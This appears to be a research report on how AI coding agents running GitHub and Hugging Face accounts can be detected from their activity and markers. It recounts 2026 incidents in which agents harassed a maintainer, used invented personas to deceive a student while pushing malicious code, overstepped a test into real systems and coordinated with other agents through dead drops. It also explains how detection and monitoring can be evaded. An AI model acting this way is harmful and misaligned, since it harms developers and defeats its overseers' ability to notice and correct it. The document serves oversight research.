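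BotHunter has no "unknown" result for inactive accounts, and it misclassified 29 bots as people after they had been inactive for three months. By default, BoDeGHa requires ten comments and BoDeGiC requires ten commits, so they gave no answer for many of the 860 accounts. Both also classify an account one repository at a time. When Abdellatif and colleagues ran BoDeGHa across many repositories, they found 610 cases in which it classified the same account as a bot in one repository and a person in another.

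### Where the labels come from

A classifier's recall only covers bots that somebody has labeled. Dey and colleagues found 13,150 bots for BIMAN by searching for "bot" in names and emails, and trained the files method on them. They acknowledged that bots trying to hide may behave differently and that BIMAN wouldn't detect them.

The BIMBAS dataset was labeled more carefully. Two raters examined every account's profile and activity and agreed on nearly all of them. But most of the candidates came from older lists of bots or had "bot" in their names. To find more, the researchers ran BotHunter on randomly chosen contributors and checked the accounts it flagged, so an existing detector could already catch these extra bots. They also kept only recently active accounts, which removed 86% of the 4,654 bots on one older list. As a result, a bot that was inactive or looked human to the raters was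 unlikely to be counted as a bot in the test.

Some of the labels are also wrong. Golzadeh and colleagues rechecked 100 of the labels they had used for BoDeGiC and disagreed with 19. They had deliberately drawn half of the sample from cases where the classifier and the label disagreed, and all 19 came from that half. Since such cases made up about a fifth of the test accounts, the share of wrong labels was probably nearer 8%. Some of BoDeGiC's measured errors were therefore correct classifications.

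The mix of accounts is a bigger problem. Almost half of the accounts in the BIMBAS test were bots, while Dey and colleagues estimated that bots are about 1% of all author IDs that commit code. The same classifier has lower precision when bots are rarer.

Dey and colleagues saw something similar when they ran BIMAN outside its test set, on 10,000 randomly chosen author IDs without "bot" in the name. It flagged 1,167. Two of the researchers examined 100 of those and judged at least nine likely to be bots. So as many as nine in ten of the flagged authors may have been people, despite BIMAN's AUC of 0.90.

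### AI agents and mixed accounts

These classifiers have two labels, bot and human, and their papers report no tests on accounts run by language models. Their features suggest that an agent that only saved its notes every few hours would look like the river gauge, and BIMBAS would probably classify it as a bot.

An agent that opened issues, reviewed code and answered comments could well pass for a person, because it would perform many types of activity and wouldn't need a template for its messages. BotHunter has already mistaken twelve ordinary bots for people when they left no comments but did several kinds of work. Labelling an agent's account as a bot or a person also wouldn't show whether anyone supervised the agent.

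An agent may also share an account with a person. Researchers call accounts with both human and automated activity "mixed" and usually exclude them from their datasets. Golzadeh and colleagues removed 78 mixed accounts from the BoDeGHa dataset. For RABBIT, the researchers discarded 30 accounts that at least one rater still couldn't classify after discussion. Chidambaram and colleagues concluded that neither existing tools nor human raters can identify mixed accounts. Golzadeh and colleagues suggested classifying each activity instead of each account, which would suit a repository that a person set up and an agent later took over. But a single push provides very little information for classification, especially if the text of its message is excluded.

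## Studies of the traces that AI coding agents leave

Since January 2026, several research groups have tested whether software can recognise the work of AI coding agents on GitHub. It often can, mostly from how agents write descriptions and commit messages. The timing of activity has added little, and none of the detection studies recorded whether a person was supervising the agent.

### Choosing among five agents

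In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) used 33,580 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests that several later studies also use. Ghaleb computed 53 features for each pull request, removed 12 that largely duplicated others, and trained a gradient-boosting model on the remaining 41.

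The model's F1 was 97.2%, an average weighted by the number of pull requests from each agent. Codex had opened 65% of the pull requests. An unweighted average across the five agents would be lower, at about 89%, mainly because the model recognised only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

The most important feature was the share of commit messages that ran to more than one line. It had 44.7% of the total "importance", a measure of how much each feature helped the model sort the pull requests. Next were a Gini coefficient for how unevenly a change was spread across files, with 10.1%, and the average length of commit messages, with 2.3%. Four of the original features described when somebody submitted the pull request (the hour, the day of the week, whether it was a weekend, and whether it was during business hours), but none of them was in the top three.

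The model classified each pull request as the work of one of five known agents. It was never given one written by a person, so its score isn't evidence that it could tell agents from people. It would have attributed a pull request from a person or a sixth agent to one of the same five. The dataset also doesn't record how closely users supervised the agents. Some users may have read every line and others none, and the model had no way to learn the difference.

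### Writing style and code

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that the most important feature in Ghaleb's first study, the share of commit messages with more than one line, had partly measured whether agents signed their commits. Many agents sign with a trailer, a line in a standard format at the end of the message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which turns a one-line message into a multi-line one. The multi-line share of Devin's commit messages was 84% with trailers and 28% without them. For Copilot, it fell from 55% to 2%. The first study had also described Codex as writing extensive multi-line messages, but Codex's messages are unusually short, with a median of 35 characters. The feature had helped to identify Codex because Codex scored low on it.

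AgenTag, the system in the second paper, therefore removes trailers, links to the agents' websites, template text and the agents' names before it computes anything. Ghaleb tested it on the same 33,580 pull requests. The table gives results for a sample in which Codex no longer dominates.

| Input to AgenTag | F1 for choosing among five agents |
|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.91 |
| Descriptions and commit messages | 0.89 |
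| 41 numerical features | 0.85 |
| Titles and descriptions only | 0.83 |
| Commit messages only | 0.77 |
| Code changes only | 0.59 |

Descriptions and commit messages distinguished agents almost as well as all the features combined. Ghaleb also tried four ways of representing the code itself, and none of them helped. Agents apparently write similar code but describe it differently, whereas earlier researchers found that human programmers can be identified by their code style.

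The 41 numerical features look closest to activity metadata, but most of them measure the length and layout of the text or the shape of the code change. Of the 53 that Ghaleb started with, only four concern timing, and those cover submission time. None of the 53 measures the intervals between pushes, the upload route or the downloads. The score of 0.85 therefore doesn't show how well an investigator could do with activity metadata alone.

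Hubs publish commit messages alongside dates, but a commit message is content, or very close to it. An investigator who analyses its style is reading what the contributor wrote, which goes further than noting when a file arrived. A storage repository may also lack the best inputs for this analysis. An agent that pushes files to its own dataset has no reason to open a pull request, so there would be no pull request description. If the agent uses the default commit message from Hugging Face's library, its commit messages won't show its style either.

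### Telling agents from people

Ghaleb also tested whether AgenTag could distinguish agents' pull requests from human ones, which the first study had not done. Ghaleb collected the commits and code for 6,403 pull requests labeled as human in AIDev and trained the system to separate them from agents' pull requests. On samples with equal numbers of both, its F1 was 0.89 with all inputs, 0.85 with titles and descriptions, and 0.65 with code alone. A stricter test used only repositories containing both kinds and kept the test repositories out of training. In that test, F1 was 0.81 with titles and descriptions.

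Equal numbers of each class make the task easier than on a real hub. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the natural proportions and classified single commits, which are closer to what a storage repository would contain. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories and removed the agents' signatures. They tested their detectors on 2.7 million recent commits, 5.9% of which carried a label from one of five agents.

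The study's best detector used word frequencies in the commit message and the code. It had an AUC of 0.859, but a precision of only 33% and a recall of 50%. It flagged about 240,000 commits, of which about 80,000 were labelled as agents' work. Some of the other 160,000 may also have been by agents, because "human" in this dataset only means that a commit had no recognised AI signature and didn't come from a known bot. The true precision could therefore be higher, but measuring it would require knowing who wrote the unsigned commits.

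The same method did just as well using only the commit messages. Much of the difference between Claude Code's messages and people's is length. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. A simple model that used only the number of words, changed lines and changed files had an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as a model with 32 features (0.792). When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code commits with human commits of similar size, the 32-feature model's AUC fell to 0.543, barely better than guessing.

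A signal that depends on wordiness is easy to remove. A user can ask for one-line messages, or put that instruction in a project file that the agent reads at the start of each session. An agent that chose its own settings could do the same.

An agent running a dead drop might also be one that no detector was trained on. Horikawa and colleagues tested this case by leaving each agent out of training in turn. With Claude Code left out, the 32-feature model still ranked its commits above human ones more often than not (an AUC of 0.70), but flagged only about 0.5% of them at the threshold chosen on the other agents. Familiar agents can also become harder to detect. The AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of its commits carried a standard template.

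### Whether timing helps

Horikawa and colleagues didn't give their detectors any dates or times, so their results can't show how useful timing would be for detection. Two other studies suggest that the hour of the day would help little. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of commits with AI-involved code fell outside working hours, only slightly more than the share of other commits.

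*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company that wanted them to double their output with AI. It counted an activity as off-hours if it was more than five hours from the developer's own usual time in 2024, so someone who usually worked at night wouldn't stand out. After the developers adopted AI, off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11% of the total. An investigator who noticed the change in one of these accounts might correctly guess that an agent had become involved, but would be wrong to conclude that the employee had left.

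Neither study covered agents that keep running while their users are away for weeks. Such an agent might push at very regular intervals or at every hour of the day, but the bot-detection experiments showed that scheduled scripts do this too.

Some evidence suggests that agents can be recognised without any text. Ghaleb cites AgentPrint, a system that identified agents from their encrypted network traffic with an F1 of 0.87. However, a hub has access only to the traffic that an agent sends to it, and an outsider has access to none of the traffic.

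### Counting the commits that agents sign

Most estimates of how much agents contribute rely on signatures, because these are easier to search for than a writing style. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) made the largest such count in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They searched World of Code, a research archive covering more than 180 million Git repositories, for four kinds of trace and checked samples of the matches by hand.

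| Trace | Example | Genuine matches, April 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | OpenHands commits under one name and email address | 100% |
| Signature in the commit message | A co-author trailer naming Claude | 90.5% |
| Addition to the author's name | "(aider)" after a developer's name | 86.8% |
| Configuration file in the repository | CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Claude Code | 92.0% |

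A search of the archive's October 2025 snapshot found 850,157 Claude Code commits. Of these, 28,154 (3.3%) had Claude's own email address in the author field. Nearly all the rest were made under other names and identified by signatures in their commit messages. A survey that only looked up agents' accounts would therefore have missed about 97% of the 850,157 commits.

The total isn't exact. Across all agents, only 75% of the message signatures that Khosravani and Mockus checked in the October sample were genuine. They also don't know how many commits had no trace at all. They call the first method "bot-account lookup", but for Claude Code it depends on the commit's email address, which anyone can fake or leave out.

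The results also depend on whether researchers count commits or pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census with AIDev and found that they cover nearly separate groups of agents. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 recognisable commits in the archive, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Part of the reason is the squash merge, a common way of accepting pull requests that combines all the commits into one and can erase the agent's name.

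Configuration files reveal a third group. In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects contained a Claude configuration file, and 36.4% of those had no commit with a Claude signature. Many ordinary projects have a CLAUDE.md file, so the file is weak evidence that a repository stores an agent's own instructions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and analysed instructions for agents from 5,998 of them, about a quarter.

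Across 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most heavily used software packages, the share of commits with an explicit AI marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Almost all of the growth was in commits that people made under their own names and that named an AI as an assistant, which went from 0.08% to 4.92% of all commits. The share made under an agent's own identity rose temporarily but was nearly the same at the end (0.41%) as at the start (0.40%).

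### Why a marker may be missing

These markers are voluntary. Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn off its trailer. Horikawa and colleagues note that Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. A sudden rise or fall in signed commits could therefore come from a software update.

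Some agents rarely mark their commits. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Codex's commits appear under the developer's GitHub login, and fewer than 2% carry any marker. A researcher who relies on markers would count the rest as human work. The AIDev dataset was assembled with more care but has the same problem. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI in 334 (5%) of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human.

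Most commits in a project written by AI agents can look like human work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Language model sessions produced all 2,778 of the project's commits, but only 464 came from accounts named after agents, and another 324 had a trailer that named an agent as co-author. The other 1,990 commits, or 72%, looked as though people had written them, partly because agents running on people's computers used the accounts already set up there, at least early in the project.

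A missing marker is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a commit. It is also weak evidence of concealment, since the user may have changed a setting, chosen a tool that doesn't sign commits, or merged the work in a way that removed the signature.

### What the markers record about people

Copilot's markers come closest to recording who is responsible. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains that each commit by Copilot's cloud agent lists Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. Each commit message also has an "Agent-Logs-Url" trailer with a permanent link to the logs of the session that produced the commit, which a reviewer can use to see why Copilot made a change.

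An investigator can learn from this who started the task, which a trailer naming only the AI doesn't show. But it doesn't show whether that person read the result, because the commit would name them even if they assigned the task and never returned. The trailer is also ordinary text in a commit message, so an investigator would need to check that it leads to a real session.

The discussion around a change might instead show whether a person supervised it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined the reviews of 33,596 agent pull requests. They found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and 16% had some visible participation by a person.

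Many human pull requests also get no visible attention from people. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. With rates this close, a lack of visible participation can't distinguish an agent from a person. It also doesn't show that agents work unchecked or that nobody was in charge, because, as Duma and colleagues point out, maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment.

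In the same repositories, 26% of the comments that people left on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Such an instruction is good evidence that somebody was directing the agent at that moment, so it could help an investigator rule out that a repository was run autonomously. But a repository without such comments might belong to someone who gives instructions in a private chat window.

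### AI authorship and supervision

A perfect detector of AI authorship would flag every commit written by an AI agent, whether or not a person supervised it. As more people use supervised agents, the detector becomes less useful for finding unsupervised ones.

The figures for heavily used packages give a rough idea of how fast this is happening. Suppose the marked commits were the only AI-written ones, and nearly all of them came from supervised agents. Marked commits made up 0.48% of the total in August 2025, so a flag would have been about 208 times as common among an unsupervised agent's commits as among everyone else's. By July 2026 they made up 5.32%, and the ratio would have fallen to about 19.

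The real figure is probably lower, because many AI-written commits have no marker. If 28% of them were marked, as in the Lean project, about 19% of all commits in July 2026 would have been AI-written, and a flag would have been about five times as common among an unsupervised agent's commits as among ordinary commits. Five is only an illustration, because that project may be unusual. If AI wrote half of all ordinary commits, the figure would be two. Real detectors would do worse, because they miss many agents and wrongly flag many people.

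On Hugging Face, where many repositories only receive data from scripts, AI-written commits may still be rare enough for a signature to narrow the search, but none of these studies measured that. A signature also wouldn't show whether a person or an agent was in charge. If the six-hourly dataset's commits all carried a Claude trailer, the river gauge would become a less likely explanation. But the trailer would be the same whether the commits came from a company whose engineers read every result or from an agent saving notes for its next session.

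## AI agents found running GitHub accounts

In 2026, people found AI agents behind GitHub accounts in at least four cases. The first clue was usually something the agent had written, such as suspicious code or an email to a stranger, and people used activity metadata later. The metadata was most useful in the case of an agent called MJ Rathbun, whose account was active for 59 hours without a long break. This is good evidence that no person was steering the agent the whole time, but it doesn't show what the agent's owner had told it to do.

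### MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project was receiving many poor contributions written with coding agents, so it had begun to require that a person understand any new code and take part in submitting it. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, which called itself MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request with a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed it.

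The account responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI and of feeling threatened by a competitor. The post mixed personal information from the internet with invented details. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) and then wrote several follow-ups.

It was easy to see that an AI was involved. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile. Crustaceans are a common emblem of OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on a personal computer. The hostile post described its author as an AI agent. It was much harder to tell whether a person had told the agent to write the post.

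Shambaugh asked his readers to help analyse the account's activity, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how. Shambaugh followed Lehmann's instructions to collect a fuller set of records, which he published for download on The Shamblog. The method needs only public data. An investigator sorts an account's actions by time and looks for a gap long enough for a night's sleep.

Shambaugh found no such gap from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the hostile post eight hours in. The original pull request and a later apology also fell within this period, as did Shambaugh's first post about the account, on Thursday.

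One person would find it very hard to work steadily through three nights. A team could do it in shifts, and a script could do it easily, but a script with fixed steps couldn't have researched Shambaugh and argued with him. The case for an agent therefore needs both the timing, which suggests that nobody was typing each action, and the text, which suggests that the program was more flexible than a script.

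Shambaugh also plotted the account's activity by time of day, but he didn't trust the result. Much of the activity was a response to other people, so he thought the plot reflected the habits of American users more than the agent's. Even an agent that checks for new comments all night has little to reply to while the people who might comment are asleep. Someone who saw only this plot might have thought the account was run by an American who kept ordinary hours.

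The 59-hour stretch is less affected by this problem. An agent can go quiet because other people are asleep, so a daily rhythm is only weak evidence of a person. But other people's schedules can't make a sleeping person active, so a long stretch without a break is evidence of automation.

### The operator's account

At first nobody said they ran the agent. In a GitHub comment, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting time on arguments with maintainers. But it also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised readers not to rely on it.

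About six days after the hostile post, a person came forward anonymously as the operator, and The Shamblog published their explanation. They had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran in OpenClaw on a virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from the operator's own files) and had its own accounts. The operator switched between AI models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. GitHub recorded the agent's actions on its site whichever model was in use, and Shambaugh had no other activity log.

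The operator had told the agent to set up cron jobs, tasks a computer runs on a schedule. These prompted it to check for mentions of its name, look for projects, write code, open pull requests and answer comments. The schedule probably explains the regular intervals in Shambaugh's data, but a simple script on the same schedule would have been just as regular.

The operator also told the agent to write frequent blog posts, which they could read instead of receiving messages. They described their own part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually told it to respond without asking them. By their account, they did not order the hostile post or read it before the agent published it. When the agent told them about the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally.

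The agent was partly supervised. The operator chose the task, read at least some of the results and could have stopped the agent at any time. But if their account is true, nobody checked the post before it went online.

The operator's story may not be true. They published it on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that they controlled the agent, but nobody could verify what they had told it. Shambaugh considered three explanations for the post and gave odds for each.

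| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Expected GitHub record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the post without instruction or approval | 75% | Active day and night |
| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | Active day and night, with the operator's messages invisible |
| A person wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | Breaks for sleep, unless people took turns |

The 59 hours count against the third explanation but don't help choose between the first two, because the operator could have ordered the post in a ten-second message without changing the public record. So Shambaugh's odds of nearly four to one for the first explanation over the second have to come from other evidence.

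Most of that evidence was in the text. The agent's posts had many features typical of AI writing, while the operator's explanation had spelling mistakes and a different voice. The apostrophes were also different, which suggested that the operator had typed the explanation in a word processor. The agent had also apologised and made no further attacks, and Shambaugh thought that somebody who wanted to cause trouble would have behaved differently. However, the operator was anonymous, had waited days to come forward and might have wanted attention.

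The third explanation has some precedent. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study of Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages. The study estimated that 54% of the activity came from people pretending to be bots, though some of them may have been prompting agents rather than writing the messages themselves.

Even if nobody ordered the post, the operator may have made it more likely. An OpenClaw agent reads a "soul document" that describes its personality. MJ Rathbun's included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. The operator said they didn't know when some of these lines had appeared, and the default document includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. Shambaugh couldn't tell whether the operator or the agent had written the combative lines.

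This was why he had asked to see the document's history. If Git had tracked the file, the commits would have shown when each line was added, but not necessarily whether the agent or the operator wrote it.

The 59 hours therefore support only the conclusion that no person steered the account throughout. They don't rule out human responsibility, since somebody had given the agent its task and accounts and left it running for six days after the post.

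Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then became inactive. Without the operator's explanation, an outsider couldn't have told whether the agent had stopped for good or was between sessions.

### Kai Gritun

MJ Rathbun never hid that it was an AI, but Kai Gritun, another agent active that month, could more easily have passed for an enthusiastic new programmer. According to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, Kai Gritun's GitHub account was created on 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and maintainers had accepted several, including some in major projects.

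The agent also emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, citing its accepted pull requests as proof of its skill. It became known through one of these emails. The metadata then showed how much the agent had done and how new its account was, which made the accepted contributions look like an attempt to build a reputation quickly.

An investigator could have noticed the account's rate of activity earlier. It averaged more than seven pull requests a day and reached a new repository about every three and a half hours. That is a lot for a two-week-old account, but a person with a coding assistant could send seven small fixes a day, and someone looking for work would have a good reason to. A bot classifier might even have taken the range of projects as evidence that a person ran the account, since BIMBAS treats work for many different owners as a sign of a person.

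The totals also don't show whether somebody approved each pull request before the agent sent it. An investigator would need the agent's logs or an honest answer from its operator to find out.

### Two invented people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had such logs for the third case because it was running the agent. In July 2026 it was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' maximum capability, it gave them internet access and switched off the AI companies' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, went beyond the exercise and tried to put harmful code into a real open-source project.

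Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code while looking for projects that would improve his GitHub profile. He posted a warning about a harmful change proposed by miraholt31, a user the agent had invented. According to Reuters, miraholt31 replied that the change was harmless, and a second invented user, presented as a German engineer named Lena Brandt, agreed.

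Their arguments made Demir doubt himself, and he asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his reasoning. He then stood by his warning, and the project's maintainer rejected the change. Demir told Reuters he had thought the hacker was human "because it was clearly lying to me." He learned it was an AI agent only when AISI contacted him.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They then searched the records of all 122 runs, both with software and by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Most of these actions were connected to a single agent's efforts. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

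GitHub's public records would have been much less informative. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July, so the two invented users' accounts were at most a few days old. An investigator might suspect two new accounts that support each other in an argument, but people also create fake accounts for this purpose. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent's effort lasted 34 hours. Most of that work happened on AISI's machines, and a person could have posted a few comments in that time with breaks for sleep.

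The agent also used activity metadata itself, reading the project's commit history to estimate when the maintainer would be online. An agent that can do this could use the same records to choose plausible hours for its own account's activity, although AISI doesn't report that this one did.

During the exercise, one agent also left public messages on GitHub that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Other agents found the instructions and followed them. This is the closest thing to a dead drop in any of these cases, but the agents were all working on the same exercise within a few days of each other, and none had to leave files for months and come back. In GitHub's public events, several agents sharing an account would have looked like one user.

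AISI's agent shows the difference between supervision and responsibility more clearly than MJ Rathbun does. Its operator, a government institute, knew which agent it was and could stop it within an hour, yet for up to three days nobody there noticed what it was doing. AISI has acknowledged that its monitoring wasn't designed to watch the test as it ran.

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. One cause was a mistake in the model's instructions, which ruled out the intended solution (Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026).

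In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also recreated the exercise in simulation to try to establish whether the model believed its targets were real. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The model attacked just as often after the researchers edited its notes to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

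This behaviour was particularly common in Mythos 5. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic restarted the episode from one point in the original record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies. The problem could also matter outside tests, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision, as AISI (2026) notes in its October account.

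These researchers could read the agent's reasoning and rerun the episode, but still found it difficult to say what the agent had understood. GitHub's activity metadata contains nothing about what an agent understood, and Demir couldn't even have used it to find out that he was arguing with a machine.

### hackerbot-claw

In the fourth case, *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes an account of that name as "autonomous or semi-autonomous". The account attacked six major open-source projects between 20 and 28 February 2026. It opened 14 pull requests and was active for about 37 hours in total. If those hours were spread over the nine days, that is about four hours a day, which one person could manage, so the total is much weaker evidence of automation than MJ Rathbun's 59 consecutive hours.

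The software company Datadog caught malicious contributions from an AI agent in its repositories. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper explain in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the company receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from inside and outside, and already had a system for detecting malicious ones. Fourteen more would not visibly change that volume, so counting pull requests wouldn't have revealed the attack.

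The hackerbot-claw account no longer exists, but a log of its activity survives. Deleting a GitHub account doesn't remove the copies of its public events that GH Archive and others have already saved, so an operator who deletes an account after an attack may not erase the evidence. An investigator would still need a reason to look up that account, and in this case the attacks provided one.

### The agents that nobody notices

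All four agents approached strangers, which gave people a reason to examine the agents' accounts. MJ Rathbun attacked a maintainer by name, Kai Gritun asked for work, and the other two tried to get harmful code into other people's projects. Nobody would have this reason to examine an agent that only saved files to its own repository, so the known cases are a biased sample of the agents that run accounts.

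Known cases could greatly overrepresent agents that contact strangers. Suppose that 1,000 agents run accounts, of which 100 contact strangers and 900 only store files, and that people discover one in ten of the first group and one in a thousand of the second. On average, people would know of ten agents that contact strangers and about one that only stores files. More than 90% of the known cases would involve contact with strangers, although only 10% of the agents behaved that way. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

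People may also mistake the agents they do notice for humans. If AISI hadn't contacted Demir, he would have gone on believing that he had beaten a human hacker, and other agents may already be on record as human attackers. A maintainer may also mistake a human newcomer for an agent and close the pull request, and nobody would hear about it. Four confirmed cases therefore can't show how often people are right when they suspect an agent.

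None of these investigations began with a search through activity metadata. Shambaugh analysed one account that he already believed belonged to an agent, and he could read everything it had written. His result shows that timing can strengthen an existing suspicion, but not that the same test could pick out an agent among millions of accounts, many of which run on schedules.

The test would be even less useful for a quiet dataset. The dataset that receives a file every six hours and the river gauge would both go 59 hours without a long break every week. MJ Rathbun's long posts and replies to particular people ruled out a simple script, but a repository that contains only uploaded files has neither.

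AISI's review is the only one of these investigations that didn't depend on a stranger's complaint. It covered every run in the exercise, including the 112 in which AISI found nothing wrong, so AISI could count how often agents had gone beyond their task. AISI could do this only because it had started all the agents itself and kept their records, whereas GitHub has no list of the agents that use its accounts.

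## Access and download logs, and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

An agent that uses a repository as a dead drop has to read it, but only the hub can see who reads what. Outsiders see at most a total download count. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and used datasets on the site as dead drops for what they found. Hugging Face concluded that an AI agent was responsible at least five days before OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. But it detected the intrusion through security monitoring, not through the datasets' upload times or download counts.

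### What a download count measures

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads on its own servers. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one IP address downloads within five minutes count as a single download, because one person may want every file in a dataset. The count includes both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which return only details such as the file's size. A program that regularly checks a dataset for changes can therefore add to its downloads without fetching any data.

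The rule depends on addresses and times, so it can produce some odd totals:

| What happens | Downloads added |
|---|---|
| One client fetches 500 files in three minutes | 1 |
| Ten students who share a university's address fetch the dataset within the same five minutes | 1 |
| One program runs on 100 rented machines, each with its own address, and each fetches the dataset once | 100 |
| One client fetches a new file every six hours for 30 days | 120 |
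| 120 people at different addresses each fetch the dataset once | 120 |

The last two rows have the same total, although one could be a dead drop and the other is a modestly popular dataset. An outsider who recorded the count every few hours might notice that it rose on a schedule, but would not know whether one client or several caused the rise.

Hugging Face counts model downloads differently. Its *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts requests for certain "query files", so that downloading a model split into twenty files doesn't count as twenty downloads. An answer on the company's forum, in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models*, adds that the usual query file is config.json, which holds a model's settings, though many software libraries have their own rule and every file in the GGUF format counts. Cloning a repository that has no recognised query file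 may not add to the count. An agent could therefore keep its notes in such a model repository and read them every hour while the public count stayed at zero.

Download counts can also go down. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a forum user who recorded popular models' lifetime totals daily found that some had fallen overnight. A lifetime total should only grow, so the hub had presumably revised them. A revision too small to matter for a model with millions of downloads could erase the only public sign of a visit to a repository that somebody reads twice a year.

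### What paying organisations can see

Organisations on Hugging Face's paid plans get more figures, mostly about themselves. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a page showing total downloads for each model and dataset an organisation has published, for the last month or for all time. These totals don't identify who downloaded anything.

A second page lists how many bytes each member of an organisation has downloaded and the date of their last download, according to Hugging Face's *Download Analytics*. It doesn't record which repositories or files they fetched, and it counts only traffic through the company's content delivery network, a set of servers that hold copies of files close to users. If an employee left in March and their account downloaded 40 gigabytes in June, an administrator could still learn from the page that a person or program is using the account.

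Hubs offer audit logs to paying organisations, and these likewise cover only activity within the organisation. They could help a company find an agent that one of its engineers had forgotten about, but they don't let an investigator see a stranger's account. An agent that signed up for a free account wouldn't appear in any audit log.

### One writer and one reader

A hub's request log can record each upload and download, including the file and the requester's address, token and client name. The hub could use these records to search for repositories where one account writes, one related client reads, and nobody else visits.

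Suppose the six-hourly dataset's log shows that every upload used the same token, that a client at the same address downloaded each new file about 40 seconds later, and that no other address appeared all month. The hub could reasonably conclude that one person or program controls both the uploads and the downloads.

The strength of the link between a writer and a reader depends on what they share. A shared token is the best evidence. A shared IP address is weaker because universities and cloud companies often put many users behind one address. A shared client name is weaker still because it is easy to fake. If an agent reads a public dataset without a token, from a newly rented machine each time, only the timing connects the reader to the writer.

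A private repository makes this easier for the hub, because reading it requires logging in, which ties every read to an account. But private repositories also exclude strangers by design, so nearly all of them lack outside visitors, and that absence has no value as a signal of an autonomous agent.

Many ordinary uses produce the same pattern:

| Use | When it writes | When it reads |
|---|---|---|
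| Private backup | Every night | Almost never, until a disk fails |
| Test pipeline (automatic checks on new code) | Whenever a developer changes the code | Seconds later, to confirm that the upload worked |
| Training checkpoints | Throughout a training run | Once, after a crash |
| A lone researcher's experiments | In bursts | From a laptop and a rented machine |
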